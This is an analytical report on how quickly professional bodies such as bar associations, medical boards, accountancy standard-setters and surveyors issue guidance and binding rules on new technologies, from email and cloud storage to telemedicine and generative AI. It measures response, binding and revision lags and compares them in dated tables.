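# Can professional self-regulation keep pace with fast-changing AI capabilities?

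## What is professional self-regulation, and how can its pace be measured?

Professional self-regulation means that the members of an occupation, or an association they run, write the rules for their own work and usually enforce them. Lawyers, doctors, accountants, dentists and engineers in many countries work under some version of it. A professional body sets standards of conduct and competence, and in the stronger versions it also decides who may enter the occupation and who must leave it. Many of these bodies date from the nineteenth century, so they have had to deal with new tools before. AI is a harder case because its capabilities can change within months. The question of pace also applies to the companies that build AI, which have begun to write rules for themselves.

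### The bargain

The usual justification for professional self-regulation starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people take problems they cannot solve to experts whose work they cannot easily judge. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) call the resulting arrangement a "grand bargain". Citizens and the state give a profession the right, often an exclusive one, to provide certain services, and in return the profession acts as gatekeeper of its own expertise. A fuller statement of the bargain, reproduced by 2Civility, a website on lawyers' professionalism, includes staying current among the duties that professions accept in exchange for these rights. They undertake to "curate and update their knowledge and methods", to train their members, and to set and enforce standards.

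Legislators made the same argument when they set the professions up. *Professional Self-Regulation and the Public Interest in Canada*, by the sociologist Tracey Adams, quotes a speaker who told British Columbia's legislature in 1886 that patients could not judge a physician's qualifications and tended to discover incompetence only "when the mischief had been done". Ontario's dental act of 1868 offered protection to the public and "certain privileges and protection" to dentists, and legislators apparently did not think the two might conflict. Writers on medicine call this arrangement a social contract. Under the contract described in *Competence-based education misses the essence of the medical profession*, doctors define and monitor their own quality standards, train their successors and control entry and removal, as long as they put patients first. American lawyers have a written version.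 The Supreme Court of Missouri writes in the preamble to its *Rules of Professional Conduct* (1994) that if lawyers meet their obligations, "the occasion for government regulation is obviated".

Some scholars dispute this account. Adams describes a school of sociologists who think professions use the public interest as a slogan to secure market privilege (the evidence is discussed later). Goddard and Brockbank (2022), in *Re‐opening Pandora's box*, observe that doctors mostly infer what the public expects of them, and conclude that the social contract may be "at worst" a fiction.

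Pure self-regulation is also rarer than the term suggests. According to Adams, people from outside the profession now hold most of the seats on the boards that regulate doctors and lawyers in Britain. Australia has moved towards independent, government-appointed regulators that take professionals' advice. Even in Missouri, a court has the final authority. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, uses the term for arrangements ranging from private ordering with no legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces.

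### Four instruments

People use "code", "rule", "standard" and "guideline" almost interchangeably, which makes claims about speed hard to compare. Four instruments need separate names.

A *binding professional rule* is one that an individual practitioner can be sanctioned for breaking. For example, lawyers who fail to comply with a "shall" or "shall not" provision in Missouri's rules for lawyers can face disciplinary proceedings.

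*Advisory guidance* explains how to meet an obligation without creating one. In the same Missouri document, each rule has a comment, and the court states that comments "do not add obligations". Model texts can look binding when they are not. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' association, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but it has no jurisdiction over lawyers, as *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out. The rules become binding only when a state adopts them, usually with few substantive changes.

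An *industry code* applies to firms. To avoid labels mandated by Congress, American video-game publishers created the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games by age and content.

A *single company's policy* covers only that company. An example is Google's AI principles, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in June 2018. Google wrote them, applies them to its own staff, and can rewrite them.

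The last three are *soft law*, meaning codes, guidance, principles and commitments that set expectations but are not directly enforced by governments. A binding professional rule falls between soft law and law that governments enforce, since a profession may draft it and a court may then adopt it.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. The phrase was in use by 2011, when Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a book with it in the title, and *The Moral Check* (2026) still uses it in its full title. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a colleague of Marchant's at Arizona State University, explained the gap in a Carnegie Council (2021) interview. He said that new technology needs money and ideas, while a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign, and the affected interests to go along, so "by definition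 it needs to be slower".

Marchant's own example is nanotechnology. In the same interview, he recalled a private meeting about 15 years earlier where US federal agencies discussed how to regulate it. Every agency expected to rely on soft law in the short term, because binding rules would require agreed definitions and measurement methods, which would take about ten years. The estimate was optimistic. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant noted that the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

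David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) proposes soft law as a second-best way to govern AI. Any organisation can issue it, and it can be amended without formal rulemaking and applied across borders. It can also address concerns, such as biased algorithms, that fall outside any one agency's remit, and several versions can be tried at once until one proves better. Marchant acknowledges its weaknesses. Responsible actors comply while others do not, firms can use a code as whitewash, and nobody can compel compliance. He therefore proposes indirect enforcement, in which insurers could make compliance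 a condition of cover and funders could make it a condition of a grant. Leading journals already do something similar for stem cell research by requiring authors to show that they followed the agreed standards.

This shows that soft law can move quickly, but not that the people responsible for it do, and advocates tend to treat the two as the same. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), for instance, describes professional codes as "constantly revised" in the light of technical advances, but some are not. The Supreme Court of Missouri adopted its preamble for lawyers in August 1994 and put it into effect in September 1995, and the preamble's revision date is July 2007. A preamble may not need much revising, so the gap of almost 12 years before that date is little evidence of neglect. The delay of more than a year between adopting the text and putting it into effect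 is more telling. Professional bodies also have committees, consultations and members who disagree, and their binding rules go through much of the same process that makes legislation slow.

### AI soft law up to 2019

Gutierrez and Marchant tried to count what soft law had produced for AI. They looked for programmes that fitted the definition, dealt with the governance of AI, and had appeared by 31 December 2019. They found 634, from more than 60 countries and regions. The OECD's *Soft law 2.0*, their summary of the work, breaks the total down by type:

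| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary programmes | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 1.9% |

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that only 20 soft-law programmes for AI dated from 2001 to 2014, while about 90% of the total came from 2017 to 2019. Governments alone created 36% of the total, which surprised Marchant, who like most people had associated soft law with the private sector.

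As of 2019, only about 30% of the 634 AI programmes (roughly 190) publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, even when staff training or a budget counted as one. Some of the others may have had mechanisms they did not publish.

The search that produced the figure of 23 covered only programmes about AI, so it would have excluded general duties, such as a lawyer's obligation to be competent, even though they apply to lawyers who use AI. It was also weighted towards English-language material. The figure does support the narrower claim that, by the end of 2019, professional codes were a very small part of what people had written specifically for AI.

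The database describes a period that has ended. In 2021 its compilers predicted that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes that forecast as a marker of the "AI ethics" era and dates the calls for more formal regulation from about 2020. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) likewise treats the dominance of soft law as an initial phase. Binding law followed in some places, but soft law kept growing alongside it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards and criticizes overlapping and competing efforts. In June 2026 the US government issued Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists called "a textbook example of soft law". The order lets companies voluntarily submit unreleased frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the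 day) for federal review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

### Three lags

Counting programmes gives no measure of speed. For that, one needs dates, and three intervals cover most of what matters.

*Response lag* is the time from a technology's general availability to the first guidance on it from the responsible body. *Binding lag* is the time from general availability to a rule on the technology that most practitioners must follow. *Revision lag* is the time between a change that makes a rule or guidance out of date and its next revision.

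In a hypothetical case, a software tool drafts reports for surveyors, and their professional body advises members to read each draft before sending it to the client. Two years after the tool's launch, a new version sends reports to clients by itself, so the advice no longer fits how the tool works.

| Date (invented) | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | The tool goes on general sale | Start of response and binding lags |
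| 1 January 2021 | The body publishes its first guidance | Response lag: 12 months |
| 1 January 2022 | The new version makes the guidance out of date | Start of revision lag |
| 1 January 2023 | A rule on the tool takes effect for most surveyors | Binding lag: 36 months |
| 1 July 2023 | The body publishes revised guidance | Revision lag: 18 months |

In American law, each state adopts its own rules, so the binding lag ends only when the adopting states cover more than half of all lawyers. That can be long after the American Bar Association has changed its model rules. A rule counts from the date it takes effect, and only if it addresses the technology in some recognisable way. Otherwise, every profession with a general duty of competence would have a negative binding lag for every future invention, which makes no sense as a measurement. Some professional bodies do argue, however, that their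 existing duties already cover AI.

In a strict sense, a body *keeps pace* if it revises its guidance before changes in capability make that guidance wrong. Whether a given lag is tolerable depends on how often such changes come. Suppose the surveyors' body always needs 18 months to react. If a change that matters comes every 36 months, its guidance is wrong half the time. If one comes every 12 months, the next change arrives before the body has responded to the last. If each revision covers only the change that prompted it, the guidance is then never right again after the first change. If each revision covers every change up to its publication date, the guidance is right for 6 months in every 24. To be right half the time when changes come every 12 months, the body would have to cut its lag from 18 months to 6.

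None of those bodies keeps pace in the strict sense, since each responds only after a change. Getting ahead requires something else, such as early access to new versions or conditional guidance ("if a tool can contact clients without approval, then ..."). A short response lag also doesn't guarantee good guidance. Collingridge's point that the earliest guidance is written with the least knowledge applies to professional bodies as much as to governments.

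A professional body can also score well on these measures by writing rules too vague to become wrong. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, expects good doctors to "keep their knowledge and skills up to date", and no new product will make that sentence false. An instruction about a named tool's error rate could be wrong after the tool's next release. Witnesses to a House of Lords inquiry in 2018 similarly thought detailed AI legislation could be out of date almost by the time it passed. Marchant calls a degree of vagueness in AI codes "inevitable and necessary" for this reason.

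Vague wording makes it harder for practitioners to know what a rule requires. Goddard and Brockbank note that every term in the General Medical Council's formula needs further clarification, and that much of the interpretation happens afterwards in tribunals, one misconduct case at a time. Marchant concedes that vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. One partial remedy is to do as Missouri does and put the lasting obligation in the rule and the detail that will date in a comment, but somebody then has to keep the comments current, and those revisions can lag too. Revision lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the text was. If the surveyors' body had published only "keep your knowledge up to date", its revision lag would have been zero throughout, but a surveyor whose software had started writing to clients would have had no advice on what to do about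 it.

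## How long did the professions take to respond to earlier technologies?

The lags for the surveyors' software were easy to compute because it had a launch date, but real technologies seldom have one. Email spread through law offices over most of a decade, and lawyers were backing up files to remote computers before anyone called it "the cloud". The best substitute for a launch date is the date of the first guidance from any of the profession's bodies, since somebody must have been using the tool by then. Measuring from that date understates the professions' delay, because it leaves out whatever time passed before the first body acted.

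### Email

South Carolina's bar was among the first to address email. In 1995 its ethics committee decided that lawyers generally needed a client's express consent before sending confidential material by unencrypted email, because the people who ran online services could read it. A year later Iowa required either encryption or consent for "sensitive material". South Carolina's committee reversed itself in 1997 "in light of the current state of technology". In *Safety in Numbers*, Masur (1999) could find no real change except that more people were using email.

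The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 99-413 on 10 March 1999. It held that unencrypted email carried "a reasonable expectation of privacy", as post, landline calls and faxes did. The question was nearly settled by then, and the ABA sided with the majority. Bill Gates had said by 1997 that Microsoft would not deal with outside lawyers who lacked email. Colorado Legal Ethics' *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (2017), a post by a lawyer who had lectured on the subject since 1998, lists eight bars that accepted ordinary email between April 1997 and September 1998, though Masur describes one of them, Arizona, as having favoured encryption.

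The committee had four years of other bars' work to read, but it still misunderstood how email travels. It reassured lawyers that messages are hard to intercept because each takes a "random" route through the internet. Masur asked how a message on a random route would ever arrive. The opinion's technical citations all led to law journal articles, and the committees had quoted one another for so long that "dynamic routing", in which equipment picks the most efficient path, had become random routing. This weakens one of Marchant's arguments for soft law, that several versions can be tried at once until one proves better. State bars did try strict and lenient versions of the email rule side by side, but on Masur's account the lenient one won because committees repeated it, not because it produced better results.

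The ABA's 1999 position on encryption stood for 18 years and two months. ABA Journal's *Read All Over* describes two committee opinions from 2011 on keeping email confidential, but the ABA did not take up encryption again until 11 May 2017, when it told lawyers that some messages may require it. It issued a revised text, Formal Opinion 477R, eight days later.

How much of that was revision lag depends on when the advice became wrong. Masur thought part of the reasoning was wrong from the start. The Colorado post describes the conclusion as right for its time, but its author had written in 2003 that the conclusion should change if interception or encryption became easier. If the advice became wrong in 2007, when the iPhone came out and lawyers began to carry client correspondence with them, the lag was ten years. For any date before 2012, the lag was at least five years.

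### Cloud storage and electronic evidence

State bars responded to cloud storage at an earlier stage. New Jersey and Nevada issued opinions on storing client files with outside companies in 2006. Clio's *A List of All the Ethics Opinions on Cloud Computing for Lawyers*, compiled by a company that sells cloud software to law firms, includes an older opinion, North Dakota's 99-03, on remote backups. Vincent's *Cloud Technology* lists opinions from 19 states issued by 2013, with a median year of 2011, five years after New Jersey and Nevada. Clio's list now covers 30 states, and its latest opinions date from 2019.

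All 19 committees concluded that lawyers may use the cloud if they take reasonable care. LawNext (2014), a legal technology website, also counted 19 states in May 2014 and found the same agreement. The Alaska Bar Association's committee wrote in *Cloud Computing & the Practice of Law* (2014) that Alaska was joining "the community of bar associations" that already held this view. Disagreement therefore can't explain why the opinions were spread over so many years, with one committee after another repeating the same work.

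State bars disagreed about how detailed their guidance should be. Pennsylvania's committee listed 15 possible safeguards. Kentucky's took no stand on any particular practice because "technology evolves every day", as ABA Journal's *Lawyers have an ethical duty to safeguard confidential information in the cloud* reports. The Illinois State Bar Association declined to set specific requirements for the same reason.

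The legal profession took longer to respond to electronic evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant material, a process called discovery, and much of that material is now electronic. The federal courts added electronically stored information to their procedural rules in December 2006. The State Bar of California addressed lawyers' competence to handle it more than eight years later, in Formal Opinion 2015-193. It held that litigators need at a minimum "a basic understanding of, and facility with," the issues, or must work with somebody who has it. In support, it cited an ABA text that California did not adopt until 2021.

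### Comment 8

The spread of Comment 8 to the ABA's Model Rule 1.1 is the most precisely dated case of a profession changing its rules for technology. Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, and the comment explains how they stay competent. In August 2012 the ABA added "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" to the comment's existing duty to follow legal developments.

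The ABA took about three years to adopt the nine words. *The Fate of Comment 8* (Rosenof, 2022) traces the process to 2009, when the ABA set up its Commission on Ethics 20/20 to study the effects of technology and globalization on law. The commission's first draft of the comment, in May 2011, did not mention technology, but its second, in September 2011, did. Some commenters feared that the second draft would ask more of lawyers than they could deliver, and others thought it unnecessary because it did not say how much knowledge was enough. As Rosenof quotes the two texts, the September draft referred to "technology" and the final version to "relevant technology". The final wording is a narrower demand, so the objectors may have won a concession, although Rosenof writes that the ABA adopted the September wording verbatim without regard to their comments.

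The new wording then had to go from state to state, and LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* gives the dates of adoption. Delaware was first, approving the change in January 2013, five months after the ABA. Puerto Rico's version took effect on 1 January 2026, more than 13 years after the ABA's vote. Montana's entry has no date. Among the other 41 jurisdictions, the median approval came in December 2015, 40 months after the ABA acted, and the median date of effect was March 2016, after 43 months. (Some entries give only one date, which has to serve as both.)

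These medians leave out the states that never adopted the comment. Browning, in *The Duty of Technological Competence and Alabama Lawyers*, names ten: Alabama, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island and South Dakota. When they are included, it took until January 2017, 53 months after the ABA's vote, for the comment to be in force in half of the 52 jurisdictions. The binding lag defined earlier depends on the number of lawyers, not the number of states. Among the large states, the comment was in force in New York and Florida by that date but not in Texas or California, so early 2017 is a fair estimate for lawyers as well.

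Failure to adopt Comment 8 is also weak evidence that a state neglected technology. New Jersey, Nevada, Alabama, Oregon and Maine are among the ten states that have not adopted it, but all five had issued opinions on cloud computing by 2013, and those from New Jersey and Nevada were among the earliest in the country. These opinions gave lawyers more specific advice than Comment 8 does.

State versions also vary. North Carolina limits the duty to "the technology relevant to the lawyer's practice", and Montana put its version in the preamble to its rules. In New York, the state bar association adopted the wording. The ABA's comments, like Missouri's, only guide how a rule is interpreted, so strictly speaking Comment 8 clarified a binding duty rather than creating one. If it still counts as the first technology rule to reach most American lawyers, the lag before a binding rule was about 22 years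 for email, counting from 1995, and about 11 years for cloud storage, counting from 2006, although the comment mentions neither technology.

### Telemedicine

Telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance, raised a harder problem for doctors than email did for lawyers. A doctor cannot easily examine a patient through a screen, and American medical licences are generally valid only in the state that issued them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the association of the boards that license doctors, published a model law on practice across state lines in 1996 and guidelines on using the internet in 2002. It replaced the guidelines 12 years later with its *Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* (2014), and replaced that policy eight years after that. State boards did not have to adopt the 2014 policy (Stewart, 2014, *Federation of State Medical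 Boards Passes Model Telemedicine Policy*).

When the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed medical practice, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) took about two years to revise its telemedicine policy. Before the pandemic, telemedicine made up a small share of all visits. In the first six months of the emergency, the number of telemedicine visits rose by more than 2,000 percent, according to FSMB's *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022). The federation's chair appointed a workgroup in May 2021, more than a year after the emergency began. Alliance for Connected Care's *Request for Comments on Draft Report on the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine* (2022) responded to the workgroup's draft in February 2022, and the delegates adopted the final text that April, 11 months after the workgroup was appointed.

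Doctors did not wait for the new professional guidance, which came after the worst of the emergency was over. States had already made the urgent adjustment by waiving or modifying their licensing rules, and one of the workgroup's tasks was to study the effects of those waivers.

Part of the revision responded to a change in the tools. The 2014 policy ruled out treatment based solely on an online questionnaire. By 2022 some questionnaires could adapt to a patient's answers, so the new policy rejects static questionnaires but allows adaptive ones if the doctor can ask follow-up questions. It also lets doctors provide follow-up care to some patients in other states without a second licence. A later section covers the dispute over whether such licensing limits had protected patients or local doctors' incomes.

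The American Medical Association (AMA) is a membership body that does not license anyone. Its ethics council reported on health websites in 2003 and on professionalism in telemedicine in 2014. In June 2015 the council asked the association's House of Delegates to adopt ethical guidelines for telemedicine. Most delegates supported them, but National Law Review's *AMA Ethical Guidelines on Telemedicine Tabled for Further Review* (2015) reports that the house voted to put them off. The house sent them back again in November. Some delegates worried about liability, and according to TSTelemed's *AMA holds off on setting telemedicine ethics policy* (2015), a committee found parts of the text impractical for specialists such as pathologists and radiologists. The guidelines passed in June 2016, after what the AMA described as three years of development.

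At the same meeting, the delegates approved the first comprehensive update of the association's ethics code in more than 50 years. The work took eight years, according to HealthExec's *AMA updates Code of Ethics to include telemedicine guidelines*. The American Hospital Association's *AMA issues updated medical ethics code, guidance for ethical practice in telemedicine* (2016) quotes the AMA's president as saying that the new code "keeps pace with emerging demands" on doctors. The 50-year gap overstates the delay, because the council kept issuing separate opinions throughout. Two of them, on giving advice by telecommunication and on health websites, already covered parts of telemedicine.

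### Accounting and computing

Accountants have an international code, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes and national bodies then adopt. The board's working group on technology reported in February 2020. The board issued its technology revisions on 11 April 2023, and they took effect on 15 December 2024 (IESBA, 2023). The project therefore took at least 58 months, including 20 months' notice after the text was final.

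Audits are affected later still, because the new rules on auditors' independence apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2024. These rules limit the technology services that a firm may sell to a company it audits. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audit under them is the one for 2025. Each country also has to adopt the rules itself. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, did so quickly, publishing its *Final Pronouncement* (2023) in November 2023, seven months after the international text.

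The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, adopted a code of ethics in October 1992 and did not replace it until June 2018, although its members build the technology and might have been expected to move fastest. The 1992 code remained the society's general statement of ethics through the arrival of the consumer web, search engines, smartphones and social media. The 2018 version calls for extraordinary care with the risks of machine-learning systems, a subject that few members would have worked on in 1992. Much of the old text was general enough to survive (honesty, privacy, avoiding harm), so the 25 years and eight months are an upper limit on the revision lag. Binding lag does not apply here, because programmers need no licence and do not have to belong to the society, so its code cannot bind most people who write software. An experiment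 discussed later tested whether the code affects their decisions.

### The intervals side by side

| Field and technology | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: email | Early state opinion (South Carolina), 1995 | First ABA opinion, March 1999 | About 4 years |
| Law: email | First ABA opinion, March 1999 | New ABA position on encryption, May 2017 | 18 years 2 months |
| Law: cloud storage | New Jersey and Nevada opinions, 2006 | Median of 19 states' opinions, 2011 | About 5 years |
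| Law: electronic evidence | Federal court rules, December 2006 | California opinion, 2015 | More than 8 years |
| Law: technology in general | ABA commission set up, 2009 | Comment 8 amended, August 2012 | About 3 years |
| Law: technology in general | Comment 8 amended, August 2012 | In force in the median adopting jurisdiction, March 2016 | 43 months |
| Law: technology in general | Comment 8 amended, August 2012 | In force in half of 52 jurisdictions, January 2017 | 53 months |
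| Medicine: telemedicine (FSMB) | Internet guidelines, 2002 | Model policy, April 2014 | About 12 years |
| Medicine: telemedicine (FSMB) | Model policy, April 2014 | Revised policy, April 2022 | 8 years |
| Medicine: telemedicine (AMA) | Work begins, about 2013 | Guidelines adopted, June 2016 | About 3 years |
| Accounting: technology in general | Working group reports, February 2020 | Revisions take effect, December 2024 | 58 months |
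| Computing: code of ethics | Code adopted, October 1992 | Replacement adopted, June 2018 | 25 years 8 months |

The rows measure different things. Some give the time a body took to produce a text once it had started, usually about three to five years. Others give the gap between versions of a text, which is much longer, from eight years to more than 25. That gap is an upper limit on the revision lag, because the old text may have stayed right for much of the time. Only the pandemic gives a clear date when practice changed, and the lag there was about two years. South Carolina's reversal on email also took about two years.

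The cases are not a random sample either. All but the accounting and computing cases are American, and people who write about professional guidance tend to pick technologies that caused trouble. A tool that a profession adopted without guidance would not appear in the table.

### Where the time went

The states took longer over Comment 8 than the ABA did. The ABA's commission spent about three years on a broad review, of which the nine words were a small part. Almost four and a half more years passed before half of the country's jurisdictions had the words in force. The text was already written, and Delaware had it in force within seven months, so the work of adopting it cannot explain the delay. State supreme courts make most of these rules alongside much other business, and they have no deadline for considering an ABA amendment.

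The AMA's delay came from its meeting schedule and its all-or-nothing procedure for ethics reports. The House of Delegates meets in June and November. Under the rules printed in AMA's *Ethical Practice in Telemedicine* (2022), delegates can adopt an ethics report, reject it or send it back, but they can amend it only to clarify its meaning, and only if the council agrees. If pathologists object to one recommendation, the whole report waits for the next meeting. Two such delays added a year to guidelines that most delegates had supported at the start. The procedure does keep a large assembly from rewriting ethical advice on the floor, which could easily make it worse.

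Consultation took less time than people often assume. The FSMB's draft was out for comment in February 2022, and the final policy passed in April. The ABA's commission published the technology wording in September 2011, and the ABA adopted it 11 months later at its annual meeting. For accountants, an outside body, the Public Interest Oversight Board, also certifies that each change to the international code followed due process and serves the public interest (PIOB, 2023). The board followed the technology revisions throughout, and its certificate is dated 11 April 2023, the day they were published, so the check added little or no time at the end. The 20 months of notice that followed were meant to give firms time to prepare.

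Ethics committees also tend to wait until somebody asks. The D.C. Bar's *Transmission of Confidential Information by Electronic Mail* sets out an inquiry before its conclusion, and the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *Formal Ethics Opinion 2015-F-159* (2015) answers a question about whether a lawyer may ethically store confidential material in the cloud. A committee that works this way cannot get ahead of practice, because the questions come from lawyers who are using the tool or about to. It can still be quicker than the courts. When Masur wrote in 1999, several years after the first bar opinions, no reported case had decided whether sending a letter by internet email waived its legal privilege.

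Most of the people who write these texts are practitioners who do it alongside their ordinary work. This slows them down and limits what they know about the technology, as the ABA's account of email routing showed. Paying staff or bringing in engineers would address both problems. More frequent meetings would speed up the work but wouldn't prevent the same mistakes.

### Did older duties already cover the new tools?

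Professional bodies reply that the date of guidance on email or telemedicine hardly matters, because the general duties of competence, confidentiality and care applied to every new tool from its first day. On this view, the guidance only spells out what lawyers and doctors already owed.

There is good evidence that existing professional rules covered new technologies before the professions adopted specific guidance. The Kansas supreme court suspended a lawyer for three months in 2008 (*In re Harris*) for trying to file a bankruptcy petition on paper after the bankruptcy court had switched to electronic filing. Rosenof reports that the judges relied on the ordinary competence rule, as Kansas did not adopt Comment 8 until 2014. In 2009, seven years before Florida approved the comment, a Florida appeal court remarked that lawyers were expected to use computer-assisted legal research. The ABA's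 reformers saw their work in much the same way, and ABA Journal's *Come the Evolution* describes their proposals as fine-tuning of existing principles. The AMA's telemedicine opinion also states that physicians' "fundamental ethical responsibilities do not change".

The best evidence may come from Opinion 90, which the Colorado Bar Association published in 1992 and which discussed cordless phones and modems. The association conceded that nobody could predict how technology would change the ways of sending or intercepting messages, and told lawyers to "exercise reasonable care" whatever the medium. A subcommittee that updated the opinion 25 years later replaced the examples but kept the conclusion.

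The cloud opinions also fit the defence. If 19 committees applied the same existing duty to a new tool and all reached the same result, a careful lawyer could probably have reached it alone. Lawyers in the slow states may have lost little by waiting, although cautious ones may have gone without cheaper software.

But *Harris* was an easy case. The bankruptcy court had ordered lawyers to file electronically, so the general duty was needed only to penalize a lawyer for ignoring that order. Most new tools arrive without such specific instructions. Telemedicine did, and doctors could not determine from "the same standard of care" whether a questionnaire was an adequate substitute for an examination. In the 1990s many states responded by banning outright any prescribing without a physical exam, and the federal government followed in 2008. By 2016 the AMA's ethics council thought such requirements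 were out of step with what telemedicine could do. Both the states and the council were trying to protect patients, and the general duty was compatible with either position.

Comment 8 has the same weakness, since it is a general duty with the word "technology" added. Browning defends the vagueness as deliberate, because a lawyer who drafts wills does not need the software that a litigator needs, and any list of required tools would soon be out of date. Rosenof thinks it exposes lawyers to discipline for failing to meet an undefined standard, and would replace the reference to technology with a training requirement. Both accept that the comment does not specify which technologies a lawyer should learn or how well. The ABA still relied on it in 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI.

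The defence therefore works for discipline but much less well for advice. Under a general duty, a disciplinary body can punish a careless professional without waiting for a new rule, but a professional who wants to be careful gets little help in working out what care requires. On email, even the experts disagreed. Iowa's committee wanted encryption or consent for sensitive messages at about the time that Illinois's was treating email as an ordinary telephone call. In South Carolina, by the bar's own reading, a lawyer who emailed a client confidential papers without asking first was acting improperly in 1996 and properly in 1998, under the same duty of confidentiality.

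## Have professional bodies responded faster to generative AI?

Unlike email and cloud storage, generative AI has a clear starting date. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Lags can therefore be measured from the launch, rather than from the first guidance as they were for the older technologies. Even on this stricter measure, the first guidance on generative AI came sooner than the first national guidance on email.

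### First guidance

The State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources* page dates its first guidance on generative AI to 16 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes the State Bar as the first lawyer regulator to issue such guidance. The State Bar's working group had watched demonstrations of AI products and surveyed every licensed lawyer in the state.

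The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch and about eight months after California acted. On email, it had trailed the early state opinions by about four years. Other states also moved quickly. Around the time of Opinion 512, 2Civility named seven states with guidance on generative AI, plus the District of Columbia.

In England and Wales, barristers and solicitors each have a representative body, which speaks for them, and a separate regulator, which can act against them for misconduct. The representative bodies responded to generative AI faster than the regulators. *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), from the Bar Council, which represents barristers, came out on 30 January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release. The Bar Council stated that the note was not "guidance" for the purposes of the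 regulator's handbook, so barristers who followed it could not be sure that the regulator agreed.

The regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2026), published its own guidance on 18 May 2026, nearly 42 months after the launch. Taddia (2026) reported in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* that no other major legal regulator in England and Wales had yet issued detailed guidance on AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had published a report on the risks of AI in November 2023, but did not issue its warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), until August 2026. Both regulators acted after courts had caught lawyers citing invented cases. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in a year.

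In medicine, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted recommendations on AI in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's launch and three months before the American Bar Association's Opinion 512. The recommendations make doctors who use AI accountable for the results, but state boards do not have to adopt them. Britain's General Medical Council relied on the general duties in its core guidance, the current edition of which took effect in January 2024 without separate rules on AI.

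Auditors in Britain waited longer, 31 months, for guidance on AI in audit. The Financial Reporting Council, a public regulator rather than a professional body, published it in June 2025 and added no new requirements. The council also reported that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

| Body | Text | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Status |
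|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of California | Practical guidance | November 2023 | 12 | Advisory |
| Bar Council | Note for barristers | January 2024 | 14 | Advisory |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Recommendations | April 2024 | 17 | Advisory |
| ABA | Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024 | 20 | Advisory |
| Supreme Court of Florida | Comments on four rules | In force October 2024 | 23 | Explains binding rules |
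| Financial Reporting Council | Guidance on AI in audit | June 2025 | 31 | Advisory |
| Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors | Professional standard | In force March 2026 | 39 | Binding |
| Bar Standards Board | Guidance | May 2026 | 42 | Explains binding rules |
| Supreme Court of Florida | Rule on court filings | In force June 2026 | 43 | Binding |
| SRA | Warning notice | August 2026 | 45 | Explains binding rules, with a threat of discipline |

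### Binding rules

Surveyors have the clearest binding rule. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which sets standards for its members and regulated firms worldwide, published its first standard on AI, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), in September 2025. It took effect on 9 March 2026, after six months' notice, compared with 20 months for the accountants' technology revisions. Members have to comply where the standard uses "must", and RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary cases.

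The standard applies when AI has a "material impact" on a surveying service, for example when a surveyor relies on an AI summary to write a report. Firms must record in writing why AI is the most appropriate tool. They must keep a register of the systems they use, with a date for reviewing each one, and a separate list of risks that they update at least quarterly. They may not upload private data without written consent from the people affected. A firm could hardly have worked out these steps from a general duty of competence.

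American lawyers have nothing comparable that covers most of the profession. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2024), an order amending the state's rules for lawyers, added generative AI to the comments on competence, confidentiality and two rules about supervision, but left the text of the competence rule unchanged. Nobody responded when the Florida Bar published the proposals for comment.

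Florida's Supreme Court went further with a rule dated 28 May 2026 (Arnold, 2026, *Florida High Court Adopts AI Policy For Lawyers*). Anyone who signs a court filing must now ensure that the authorities it cites exist and the citations are accurate. Judges can punish violations with a reprimand, an order to pay fees or dismissal of the case, according to ABA Journal's *Florida Supreme Court issues new AI rules for lawyers*.

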